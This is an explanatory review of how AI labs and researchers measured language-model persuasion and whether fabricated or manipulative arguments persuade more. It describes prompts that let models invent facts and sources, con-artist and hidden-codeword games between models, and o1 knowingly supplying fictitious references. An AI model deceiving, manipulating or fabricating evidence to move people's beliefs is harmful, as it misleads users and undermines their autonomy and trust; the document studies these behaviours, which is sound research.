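# What AI labs' persuasion studies found about deceptive and honest arguments

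## What the labs measured and what counts as deceptive

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write an argument for almost any position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make those three chatbots, have each published tests of how well such arguments persuade people. In one common kind of test, a person states how much they agree with a claim, reads an argument or talks with a model, and then answers the same question again. The change between the two answers is called the belief shift. Other tests instead ask judges how persuasive a text seems to them.

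Some of the tests also vary how honest the argument is. "Deceptive" can mean at least three things, and the labs did not all test the same one.

### Why labs test persuasion, and where they report it

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an April 2024 Anthropic post by Esin Durmus and colleagues, gives two reasons for studying persuasion. Companies, doctors and politicians all use it, so it is a rough gauge of how close models come to human skill. It may also feed misuse, such as disinformation or talking people into acting against their own interests. OpenAI was more concerned about cost. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the original version of its policy for rating dangerous capabilities, argues that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing. At Google DeepMind, King (2026),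 in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, described a new "Critical Capability Level" for manipulation, a threshold in the company's safety policy for abilities that somebody could misuse to cause severe harm.

Labs now also have a legal reason to test persuasion, though it came too late to explain the tests of 2024. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most advanced models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). The code is voluntary, its drafters say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful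 manipulation broadly, to include the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It lists persuasion alongside deception as a means of manipulation, so a campaign with no false statements could fall under the definition.

The rules require an assessment but don't settle how to do it. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets rules of this kind. The company lists harmful manipulation as a risk, describes its own approach as "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than testing before release.

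Many of the results appear in system cards, the reports that labs publish with their models to describe safety tests and their results. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 covers many topics, including training data, refusals of harmful requests, invented facts, bias, outside testers' findings and a set of dangerous capabilities. Only a few pages are about persuasion, which leaves less room to explain the methods than a research paper would have.

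Labs use such tests to assign risk ratings. Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, staff compared test results with thresholds, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then rated each category of danger Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company rated each model before and after adding safety measures. It could release a model only if the later rating was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. For persuasion, Low meant that a model was roughly as persuasive as a low-quality article, and Medium meant that it was roughly as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed. High meant that it was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and Critical meant that it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

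All four are levels of strength. OpenAI counted its deception tests under persuasion, but the scale does not distinguish a model that persuades people honestly from one that lies to them. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

### Claims, evidence and tactics

A persuader can argue for a true claim, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or a false one, such as that Sydney is. When a question has a right answer, a study can measure the truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

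A text can support a claim with fabricated evidence, meaning facts, statistics or sources that the writer invented, whether the claim itself is true, false or a matter of opinion. For example, two texts might argue that a city should cut its speed limit to 20 miles an hour, which is an opinion with no correct answer. If one cites real accident figures and the other cites figures from a study that never took place, only the second uses fabricated evidence. Anthropic's experiment falls into this category because one of its prompts allowed the model to make up facts and sources for opinions such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated".

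Persuasive texts can also use manipulative cues, which are tactics that work around a person's reasoning, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. A text in favour of flu vaccination can set out how far the vaccine lowers the risk of a hospital stay and what the side effects are, or it can ask readers how they will live with themselves if their grandmother catches the flu and dies. The second text works through guilt, but it need not contain anything false, because flu does kill old people.

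Whether a claim is true is a separate question from how someone argues for it. The two are easy to confuse because the worst cases involve both falsehood and dishonest methods, as when a swindler pushes a false claim with forged documents and a deadline. But a persuader can also argue for a false claim using only real evidence, by leaving out whatever counts against it, and people sometimes invent evidence for claims that turn out to be true.

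This limits what any one result can show. If readers shift further after texts with invented figures, that doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. The gain may come from having precise numbers, and an advocate of the true claim could invent those too. If persuaders do better with true claims, good evidence may be easier to find for those claims, and the result leaves open whether a few invented statistics would have helped even more. Appeals to guilt might fail to persuade in a study while fake citations work very well, since readers can notice a guilt trip but can't tell that a citation is fake without looking it up.

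### Google DeepMind's definitions

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, has the most careful definitions from any of the three labs. The company's large human study, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), builds on those definitions.

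Persuasion is the umbrella term. It means influence over a belief or an action that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which sets it apart from coercion. Under it sit two kinds of influence:

- **Rational persuasion** works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- **Manipulation** works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" a person's decision-making.

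Deception is a kind of manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Plenty of manipulation involves no false belief, as the flu example shows. Not every appeal to emotion counts as manipulation, since El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account.

Fabricated evidence is manipulation under these definitions because it misrepresents information, but a count of manipulative cues may miss it. An essay full of calmly presented, invented statistics could score zero on the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

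Selective use of true facts is also hard to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a mechanism of persuasion, but they group it with framing effects and default options, which they place at a lower level of risk than deception. They also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

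The definitions depend on how the persuasion works, and persuasion can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy. Outcome harm is whatever goes wrong afterwards because of what the person came to believe or do. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion does so if, for example, someone with good arguments persuades a parent to cook a nutritious meal and the child turns out to be allergic to one of the ingredients.

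Google DeepMind's public summary blurs the distinction between method and result. King contrasts a model that gives you facts for a healthcare decision that improves your well-being with one that uses fear to push you into a decision that harms your health. These examples differ in both method and result. The summary omits the cases that would test the distinction, where fear leads to a good decision or facts lead to a bad one.

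Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm and outcome harm separately. They treated the share of a model's replies that contained a manipulative cue as a sign of process harm. For outcome harm, they measured changes in what participants believed and did, as a stand-in, because researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to find out whether a model could. EU rules define manipulation mainly by its results, but the researchers defend looking at process because a model's behaviour is what a lab can reliably observe before release.

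Akbulut and colleagues set up two test conditions. In explicit steering, the model gets a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. In non-explicit steering, it gets the hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. The second condition is only partly honest, because they write that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and a model with a hidden goal does not meet that standard even if its facts are accurate.

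### Four ways to put a number on persuasion

Anthropic measured **belief shift** by asking people to rate their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support) before and after reading an argument, then subtracting the first rating from the second. If three readers go from 3 to 4, 5 to 5 and 2 to 4, their shifts are 1, 0 and 2, and the average is 1.0. An average shift of 0.5 could come from half the readers moving one point or from one in ten moving five, with the rest unchanged. The scale also can't record an increase in support from someone who starts at 7.

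OpenAI's **"percentile"** is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade for persuasiveness than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI took posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and evaluators graded replies written by people and by a model from 1 to 5. For example, if three human replies get grades of 2, 3 and 5 and two model replies both get 4, the model's reply gets the higher grade in four of the six possible pairs, so the model is at the 67th percentile.

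The evaluators grade how persuasive a reply is, not whether it changed their own views, so the 67% figure doesn't mean that the model persuades 67% of readers. It also doesn't measure how far apart the ratings of model and human replies are. If every human reply averaged 3.0 and every model reply 3.1, the model would be at the 100th percentile with a lead that hardly anyone would notice.

To measure the **win rate**, OpenAI showed people two short political messages that argued for the same side but came from different models, and asked which they found more persuasive. If people choose model A's message in 120 of 200 comparisons, its win rate is 60%. A win rate of 50% is a tie. The calculation is similar to the percentile's, except that the same person sees both texts and picks one. The win rate only compares the models with each other, so model A could score 60% even if neither model's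 messages would change any voter's mind.

An **odds ratio** compares the odds of an event in one group with the odds in a control group. The odds are the number of people the event happened to divided by the number it did not happen to. Suppose 40 of 100 people switch sides on a question after chatting with a model, while 25 of 100 switch in a control group that only reads information cards. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, in the chat group and 25/75, or 0.33, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

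An increase from 25 people in 100 to 40 doubles the odds, but it is only 1.6 times as many people. When an event is rare, the odds ratio can make a small change look large. An increase from 1 person in 100 to 2 also gives an odds ratio of about 2, though it adds only one person.

Akbulut and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 and recorded a "flip" when someone who began on the opposite side from the model crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, but a larger move from 10 to 45 does not. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so an odds ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation worked no better than the cards. People in both groups might still have changed their minds.

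## Anthropic's April 2024 experiment

Anthropic ran its experiment to learn whether newer and larger models are more persuasive. The finding about deception was a by-product, which the company reported in a few sentences among the study's limitations.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm opinions, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words in its favour, with a bonus for the most persuasive writing. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Two were small (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and three were large (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time).

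Each model worked from four prompts:

- **Compelling Case** asked for an argument that would convince someone who was undecided, sceptical or even opposed.
- **Role-playing Expert** told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and to mix "pathos, logos, and ethos", the classical terms for appeals to emotion, to logic and to the speaker's credibility.
- **Logical Reasoning** asked the model to justify the claim with "convincing logical reasoning".
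- **Deceptive** gave the model "freedom to make up facts, stats, and/or 'credible' sources".

Three people read each argument, and its score was their average belief shift on the seven-point support scale. In all, 3,832 people took part.

As a control, the researchers showed people arguments that Claude 2 wrote against settled facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C. Any change in people's views on these facts would probably come from inattention or random error.

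### How the models compared with people

Human writers had the highest average score. Claude 3 Opus scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among both the small and the large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

A gap can be real without being statistically significant, but other studies also found no clear evidence of one. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, not including Anthropic's experiment. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, though results varied widely between studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes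 a comparison of 24 models in which Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than the human baseline.

Anthropic averaged each model's score over all four prompts. One prompt allowed the model to make things up, so a quarter of the score that put Claude 3 Opus level with human writers came from arguments that could include fabrications. Anthropic gave the human writers only a length and a side to take, with no instructions about honesty.

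### The "Deceptive" prompt

Anthropic found that the Deceptive prompt was "the most persuasive overall". Emotional and rhetorical language was less persuasive than logic and evidence, "even if that evidence was inaccurate". The company suggested that people may not always check what they read.

The comparison between prompts is based on less data than the number of participants suggests. The post doesn't give the number of arguments each model wrote per claim under each prompt. If it was one, each combination of model and prompt produced 56 arguments and, with three readers per argument, 168 ratings. The released data fit this assumption. Five models, four prompts and 56 claims would produce 1,120 arguments and 3,360 ratings, and the 168 human-written arguments would add 504 ratings, for a total of 3,864. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna,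 Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026), which used the data, reports 3,939 samples. The other 75 presumably come from the control.

Across all five models, each prompt has 840 ratings. A standard deviation of one point in the shifts is plausible if most people moved by zero or one. Two prompts would then have to differ by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale to pass the usual 5% significance test, or by about 0.2 points within a single model. Four prompts make six possible pairs, and a careful analyst would require a larger gap to account for that many comparisons.

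Anthropic published significance tests for the differences between models and between models and people, but not for the differences between prompts. It charted the prompts' scores but didn't state in the text how far ahead the Deceptive prompt was. It also noted that prompts worked differently on different models, so the Deceptive prompt may not have scored highest for every model, even though it did overall.

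Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because the prompts differed in more than honesty. In Anthropic's description, only the Deceptive prompt mentioned statistics and sources, so its arguments may have contained more of both. The other three prompts did not forbid fabrication, and language models sometimes make up facts even when not told to. Anthropic describes no fact-check of the arguments, so it is unclear how much fabricated evidence each prompt produced. Readers may have responded to precise figures and named sources, whether or not these were real. To separate the effect of fabrication from the effect of citing evidence, a study would need a second prompt that asks for as many figures and sources but requires real ones. Some later experiments included an instruction to use only accurate arguments.

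The claims were opinions, neither true nor false, so the experiment can't show whether models have a truth advantage. At most, it shows that permission to invent evidence helps persuade readers of an opinion they haven't thought much about.

Only the control involved false claims. Participants read one short essay by Claude 2 disputing a fact that most people learn at school, such as that water freezes at 0°C, and the average shift was close to zero. This is some reassurance that people in the main experiment weren't just reporting a change to please the researchers, though even an eager participant might hesitate to deny such a well-known fact. The result is weak evidence about false claims on unfamiliar subjects, because something like an invented statistic about content moderation is much harder to recognise as false.

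### How others used the study

Early press coverage led with the comparison between models and people. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), and Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* emphasised that larger models did better. Researchers have mostly cited the study for the same comparison. As recently as October 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, by Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, listed it among studies in which models matched or outdid human persuaders.

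Anthropic released its claims, arguments and scores, and at least two teams have reanalysed them, though neither compared the four prompts. Labruna and colleagues used the data to test a method for predicting how readers would rate a claim after reading an argument. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), Gong, Wang and colleagues scored each text on 15 rhetorical features and looked for those associated with larger shifts. In Anthropic's data, signs of authority and credibility stood out, while statistics, named sources and similar marks of evidence were only weakly associated with persuasion. This seems to count against the idea that invented figures made the arguments persuasive, although a "credible" source could also count as a sign of authority. The evidence is weak either way, because a model using those 15 features classified only 52% of the Anthropic cases correctly.

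Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, borrowed Anthropic's topics and its idea of letting a model fabricate. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured belief shift on a seven-point scale. The model argued without special instructions in one version, and in another it had to use statistics with sources, which it could invent if it found no real ones. The average shifts were 0.78 and 0.82 points respectively, each with a margin of error of about 0.45, so the study found no gain from fabrication but could easily have missed one.

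In a third version, which reached 1.15 points, three copies of the model planned replies together using fabricated statistics and the participant's personal details. That version changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fabricated statistics. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate fabricated statistics from genuine ones. Anthropic's experiment has the same limitation.

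At the end of 2024, it was still unclear whether models persuade mostly through falsehoods and emotional manipulation or by selectively arranging true facts. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) called this perhaps the most crucial question about how models persuade. They argued that safeguards could target falsehoods and emotional manipulation, but that deception through selective use of facts would be harder to detect.

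### A larger test of whether accuracy matters

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British participants, some of whom took part more than once, discussed politics with one of 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An AI system then extracted 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages and used web search to rate the accuracy of each. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

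The format was also closer to how people use chatbots. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas Anthropic had tested only single essays. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and at least a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Each model received one of eight prompts. The prompt that stressed facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The basic prompt also did better than moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that evidence persuades people more than rhetoric does.

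The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Comparing prompts, they found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

Most of the claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. But the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. Under the prompt that stressed facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other prompts, it made fewer than 10 per conversation, and 78% were accurate.

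Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how changing the model or its training affected persuasion and accuracy. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade most, and the system sent that one. In another, the researchers trained the models to imitate transcripts of persuasive conversations. In the arm closest to Anthropic's Deceptive prompt, they told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model made by Meta, to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary prompt that stressed facts. The last row of the table comes from this arm.

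| Change | Effect on persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to fabricate (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

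The instruction to fabricate thus produced more false statements but no more persuasion. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers compared two prompts that both called for information, so a difference in the amount of evidence is a less likely explanation for the result. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 1.7-point loss to a 0.3-point gain, so the instruction is unlikely to have made the arguments much more persuasive.

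But the test was weak, because the instruction made only about one additional claim in every 40 inaccurate. A model that invented most of its evidence might be more or less persuasive. The researchers also analyzed all their conditions together and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, a larger number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where several of the researchers work, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that the findings linking persuasion to inaccuracy "do not imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones". AISI suggests that a model supplying many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using less reliable material.

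In the newsletter essay *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford accepts that account and finds it encouraging, because it means that models persuade with evidence and argument, as people do. He expects models that keep getting facts wrong to lose people's trust, and their influence with it. That could happen over many encounters, but in these experiments the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one despite its higher rate of errors.

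Anthropic's claim about evidence is better supported than its other claim. In the *Science* study, people were persuaded by large numbers of apparent facts even when many were wrong. The study found no sign that making up facts increased persuasion.

### How persuasive newer models are

Anthropic compared Claude with ordinary people who had no training in persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a tougher comparison, real campaign advertisements. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to chat with one of four models, watch an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or see something unrelated to politics. The chats raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The chats also raised opposition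 to a minimum wage increase by nearly 14 points. A technical fault had blanked out the minimum wage advertisement, so the researchers compared this result with an adjusted figure from an earlier study, about 6 points.

All four models beat the advertisements on both issues. The comparison is a fair guide to what a campaign could achieve with each tool, but the chats gave people far more material than the advertisements did. In a typical chat, the model wrote over 600 words and responded to what the person said.

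A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but did not compare them with an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the most people (about 19 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12). Claude also led in the first experiment. The second experiment's results are uncertain enough that the exact order could be different, and both experiments covered the same two issues.

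The two experiments also suggest that evidence isn't always more persuasive than other approaches, and that its advantage depends on the model. Chen and colleagues reused the prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study, and on average it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect slightly, from 17 points to 20, but it cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. The researchers also rated the tactics used in 4,790 conversations. Using sources and numbers had no association with attitude change, while suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest. These are only correlations, since a model might suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree.

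Some comparisons of 2026 models use simulated people and automatic scoring, although Anthropic found in 2024 that automatic scoring matched human judgements poorly. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods and ran them on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight most reliable methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. This is partly because capable models often refuse manipulative tasks, and the researchers counted a refusal as zero persuasion. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that a model was unwilling to manipulate people, even if it was able to.

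## Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's tests, 2024 to April 2025

In March 2024, a few weeks before Anthropic's post, Google DeepMind published persuasion results in a paper on dangerous capabilities in its Gemini 1.0 models. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. OpenAI published persuasion tests from August 2024 to February 2025, then removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025.

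### Persistence in Google DeepMind's tests

In a test called "Click Links", a Gemini model chatted with a person and tried to get them to click on a link. The test measured what people did, whereas Anthropic measured what people said they believed.

A critic asked why Gemini Ultra did worse than Gemini Pro on many of the persuasion tasks, although Ultra was clearly the stronger model. The critic doubted that safety training had caused this by making Ultra reluctant to manipulate people, because Ultra also did worse in an "honest mode", where safety training should not have hurt its performance.

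One of the paper's authors, speaking personally, replied that factors other than the models' capabilities drove many of the persuasion results. In Click Links, a model could do surprisingly well just by repeating its request. The author had expected this to make people suspicious, but it seemed to make them more likely to click. The author thought the models had probably learned to follow their instructions in every message without looking further ahead, rather than choosing persistence as a strategy. The author guessed that Ultra may have been subtler and scored lower as a result.

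Repeating a request is neither a lie nor an argument, and it isn't among the eight manipulative cues that Google DeepMind later counted. If repetition can raise the score, a gap between an honest and a dishonest version of Click Links would be hard to interpret unless the models repeated requests equally often in both.

The author added that the models had little help from extra tools or software in the persuasion tests, so more effort might have produced higher scores. Another commenter wanted a human baseline and asked whether, if a human scammer fools 2% of people, a superhuman persuader would fool 3% or 30%.

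### GPT-4o against professional writers and human voices

OpenAI did use human baselines. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes one study of text and one of voice.

In the text study, GPT-4o wrote articles and chatted with people about abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. OpenAI compared the effect on people's opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it came out ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons. (The 12 are presumably two AI formats, three topics and two groups of participants, liberals and conservatives.)

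OpenAI doesn't say whether "ahead" means a statistically significant lead. If it means any lead, three is a poor result, because an equally persuasive model would be ahead in about six comparisons by chance. Three significant leads would be more impressive, since chance would rarely produce that many.

OpenAI had set its thresholds in advance, and the text result "marginally" crossed from low risk into medium. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o was rated low in the other three, so persuasion alone made it medium risk overall, the highest rating at which OpenAI's policy allowed a model's release.

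The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. They listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured the effect on "hypothetical party preferences" immediately and a week later.

| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
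| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the immediate effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk. Little of GPT-4o's effect remained after a week, but the human speakers' effect faded almost as much. Effects lasted longer in the later *Science* study of political conversations, where at least a third remained after a month. This may be because people have less reason to hold on to a hypothetical preference than to an opinion on a real issue.

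The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech. The studies measured different outcomes, and one compared GPT-4o with a professional writer while the other compared it with a human speaker.

Neither study separates deceptive from honest persuasion. OpenAI mentions no instructions about accuracy and no fact-check, so GPT-4o's articles may have been entirely accurate or partly invented. OpenAI could have tested whether invention made the articles more persuasive by having GPT-4o write two for each position, one limited to real evidence and one free to make things up, and then checking that they differed in accuracy.

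The omission matters because OpenAI used these results to answer a concern about false claims. Its red teamers, people recruited to look for dangerous behaviour, got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Some of them worried that this material would be more persuasive when spoken, especially with emotion. OpenAI cited its persuasion ratings in response, medium for text and low for voice. But it describes no condition in which GPT-4o argued for false claims, so the ratings are little evidence about whether speech makes such claims more persuasive.

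### The four tests of o1

By December 2024, OpenAI had replaced these studies with four other tests, which it ran on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. People judged the texts in two of the tests, and the other two were games between models.

In the **ChangeMyView** test, OpenAI collected 3,000 grades for replies to posts on the Reddit forum of the same name. o1, two related models and GPT-4o scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile.

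Four months earlier, GPT-4o had been no more persuasive overall than professional writers. That is compatible with the Reddit result, because Reddit users are easier to beat than professional writers and the Reddit test's graders judged the replies rather than reporting whether their own opinions had changed.

OpenAI doesn't mention accuracy in its description of the grading, and an evaluator who doesn't look up a statistic has no reason to mark it down for being invented. OpenAI could have fact-checked the replies and compared the grades of accurate and inaccurate ones without recruiting new participants.

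In OpenAI's political messages test, a version of o1 without the final safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two were about equal. OpenAI couldn't test the release version because that version refused to write political persuasion.

In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI reported a second, slightly different win rate for o1 against GPT-4o, 53.3%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may be noise, or GPT-4o may have changed between the two tests, since the opponent was the latest version in use.

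This test came closest to Anthropic's design, because OpenAI prompted the models to use several strategies, including disparagement, sarcasm, virality and logical reasoning. But it reported only one overall win rate for each model. A breakdown by strategy wouldn't have shown which worked best, because OpenAI compared only messages written from the same prompt, never a logical message with a sarcastic one. OpenAI doesn't list fabrication among the strategies, so the test has no equivalent of Anthropic's "Deceptive" prompt.

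**MakeMePay** is a game in which one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the mark. The con artist is told to manipulate the mark into making a payment, and GPT-4o is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. Across 1,000 conversations, o1 got a payment in 27% and collected 4% of the available money. The version without the final safety training got a payment in 24% and collected 5%, so the training made no clear difference.

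The con artist's role involves deception by design, and the test has no honest role to compare it with. OpenAI could have added a fundraiser who had to tell the truth and was collecting for a real charity. The difference in payments would have roughly measured how much lying adds, at least against GPT-4o. A game between two models can't show whether people would fall for the same appeals.

In **MakeMeSay**, one model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without arousing suspicion. The first model loses if GPT-4o can identify the codeword afterwards. OpenAI reported that the o1 models did about 20% better than GPT-4o in the same role.

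The persuader has to hide its goal, but it doesn't have to say anything false. It could win by chatting truthfully about shipping fruit until GPT-4o said "crate". An honest version of the game is hard to imagine, because a model that openly asked GPT-4o to say "crate" would give away the codeword and lose.

OpenAI did look for invented evidence elsewhere in the same document. It had GPT-4o read the reasoning and answers that o1 models produced for about 100,000 synthetic prompts, and GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the answers as deceptive. In about a quarter of those, the model seemed to know that it was making something up. Usually it had been asked for references and supplied plausible but fictitious ones, without any instruction to deceive. OpenAI didn't check whether the models also invented sources in the persuasion tests, or whether doing so made their arguments more convincing.

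### Fewer human judges in early 2025

OpenAI used all four tests again for o3-mini, but soon began to drop those that relied on people. It left out the political messages when it tested deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. For GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, OpenAI (2025) reported only the two games. It rated all four models medium risk for persuasion.

| Model | Tests with human judges | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMeSay: games won |
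|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reddit replies, political messages | 27% | about 20% above GPT-4o |
| o3-mini (without final safety training) | Reddit replies, political messages | 79% | 73% |
| Deep research | Reddit replies | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | None | 57% | 72% |

The results of the games were erratic. OpenAI had suggested that more intelligent models did better at the codeword game. Its deep research model beat GPT-4.5 on most of OpenAI's other dangerous-capability tests, but it won the codeword game only 24% of the time and did worse than GPT-4o.

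In the con-artist game, GPT-4.5 got paid more often than deep research but collected less money, because it asked for small amounts, with lines such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." A person in real need could say the same thing honestly. The game is scored on whether the mark pays, regardless of whether the appeal is true.

In the system card for deep research, OpenAI wrote that it was "reconsidering" its approach to these tests, because the danger depends not only on how persuasive a text is, but also on how a campaign personalises its messages, how widely it distributes them and how it presents them over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its platform often relied on "repeated exposure or emotional reliance", which a test using a single essay or short game doesn't measure.

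The company also argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion, however good its arguments, because it was slow and expensive to run. This is a reasonable point about propaganda, but speed and expense matter less to a fraudster with a single wealthy target.

### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

On 15 April 2025, less than two months after the GPT-4.5 results, OpenAI published a new version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It tracks three categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible without advanced AI) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

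OpenAI said it removed persuasion because "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." It didn't say which of the five criteria these risks failed. It also argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and gave as one example its work on content provenance, meaning technical standards and state laws that help people tell where a picture or text came from. Provenance labels can show that a machine wrote an article, but not whether the article is true.

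According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, the company would replace the ratings with its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant for catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

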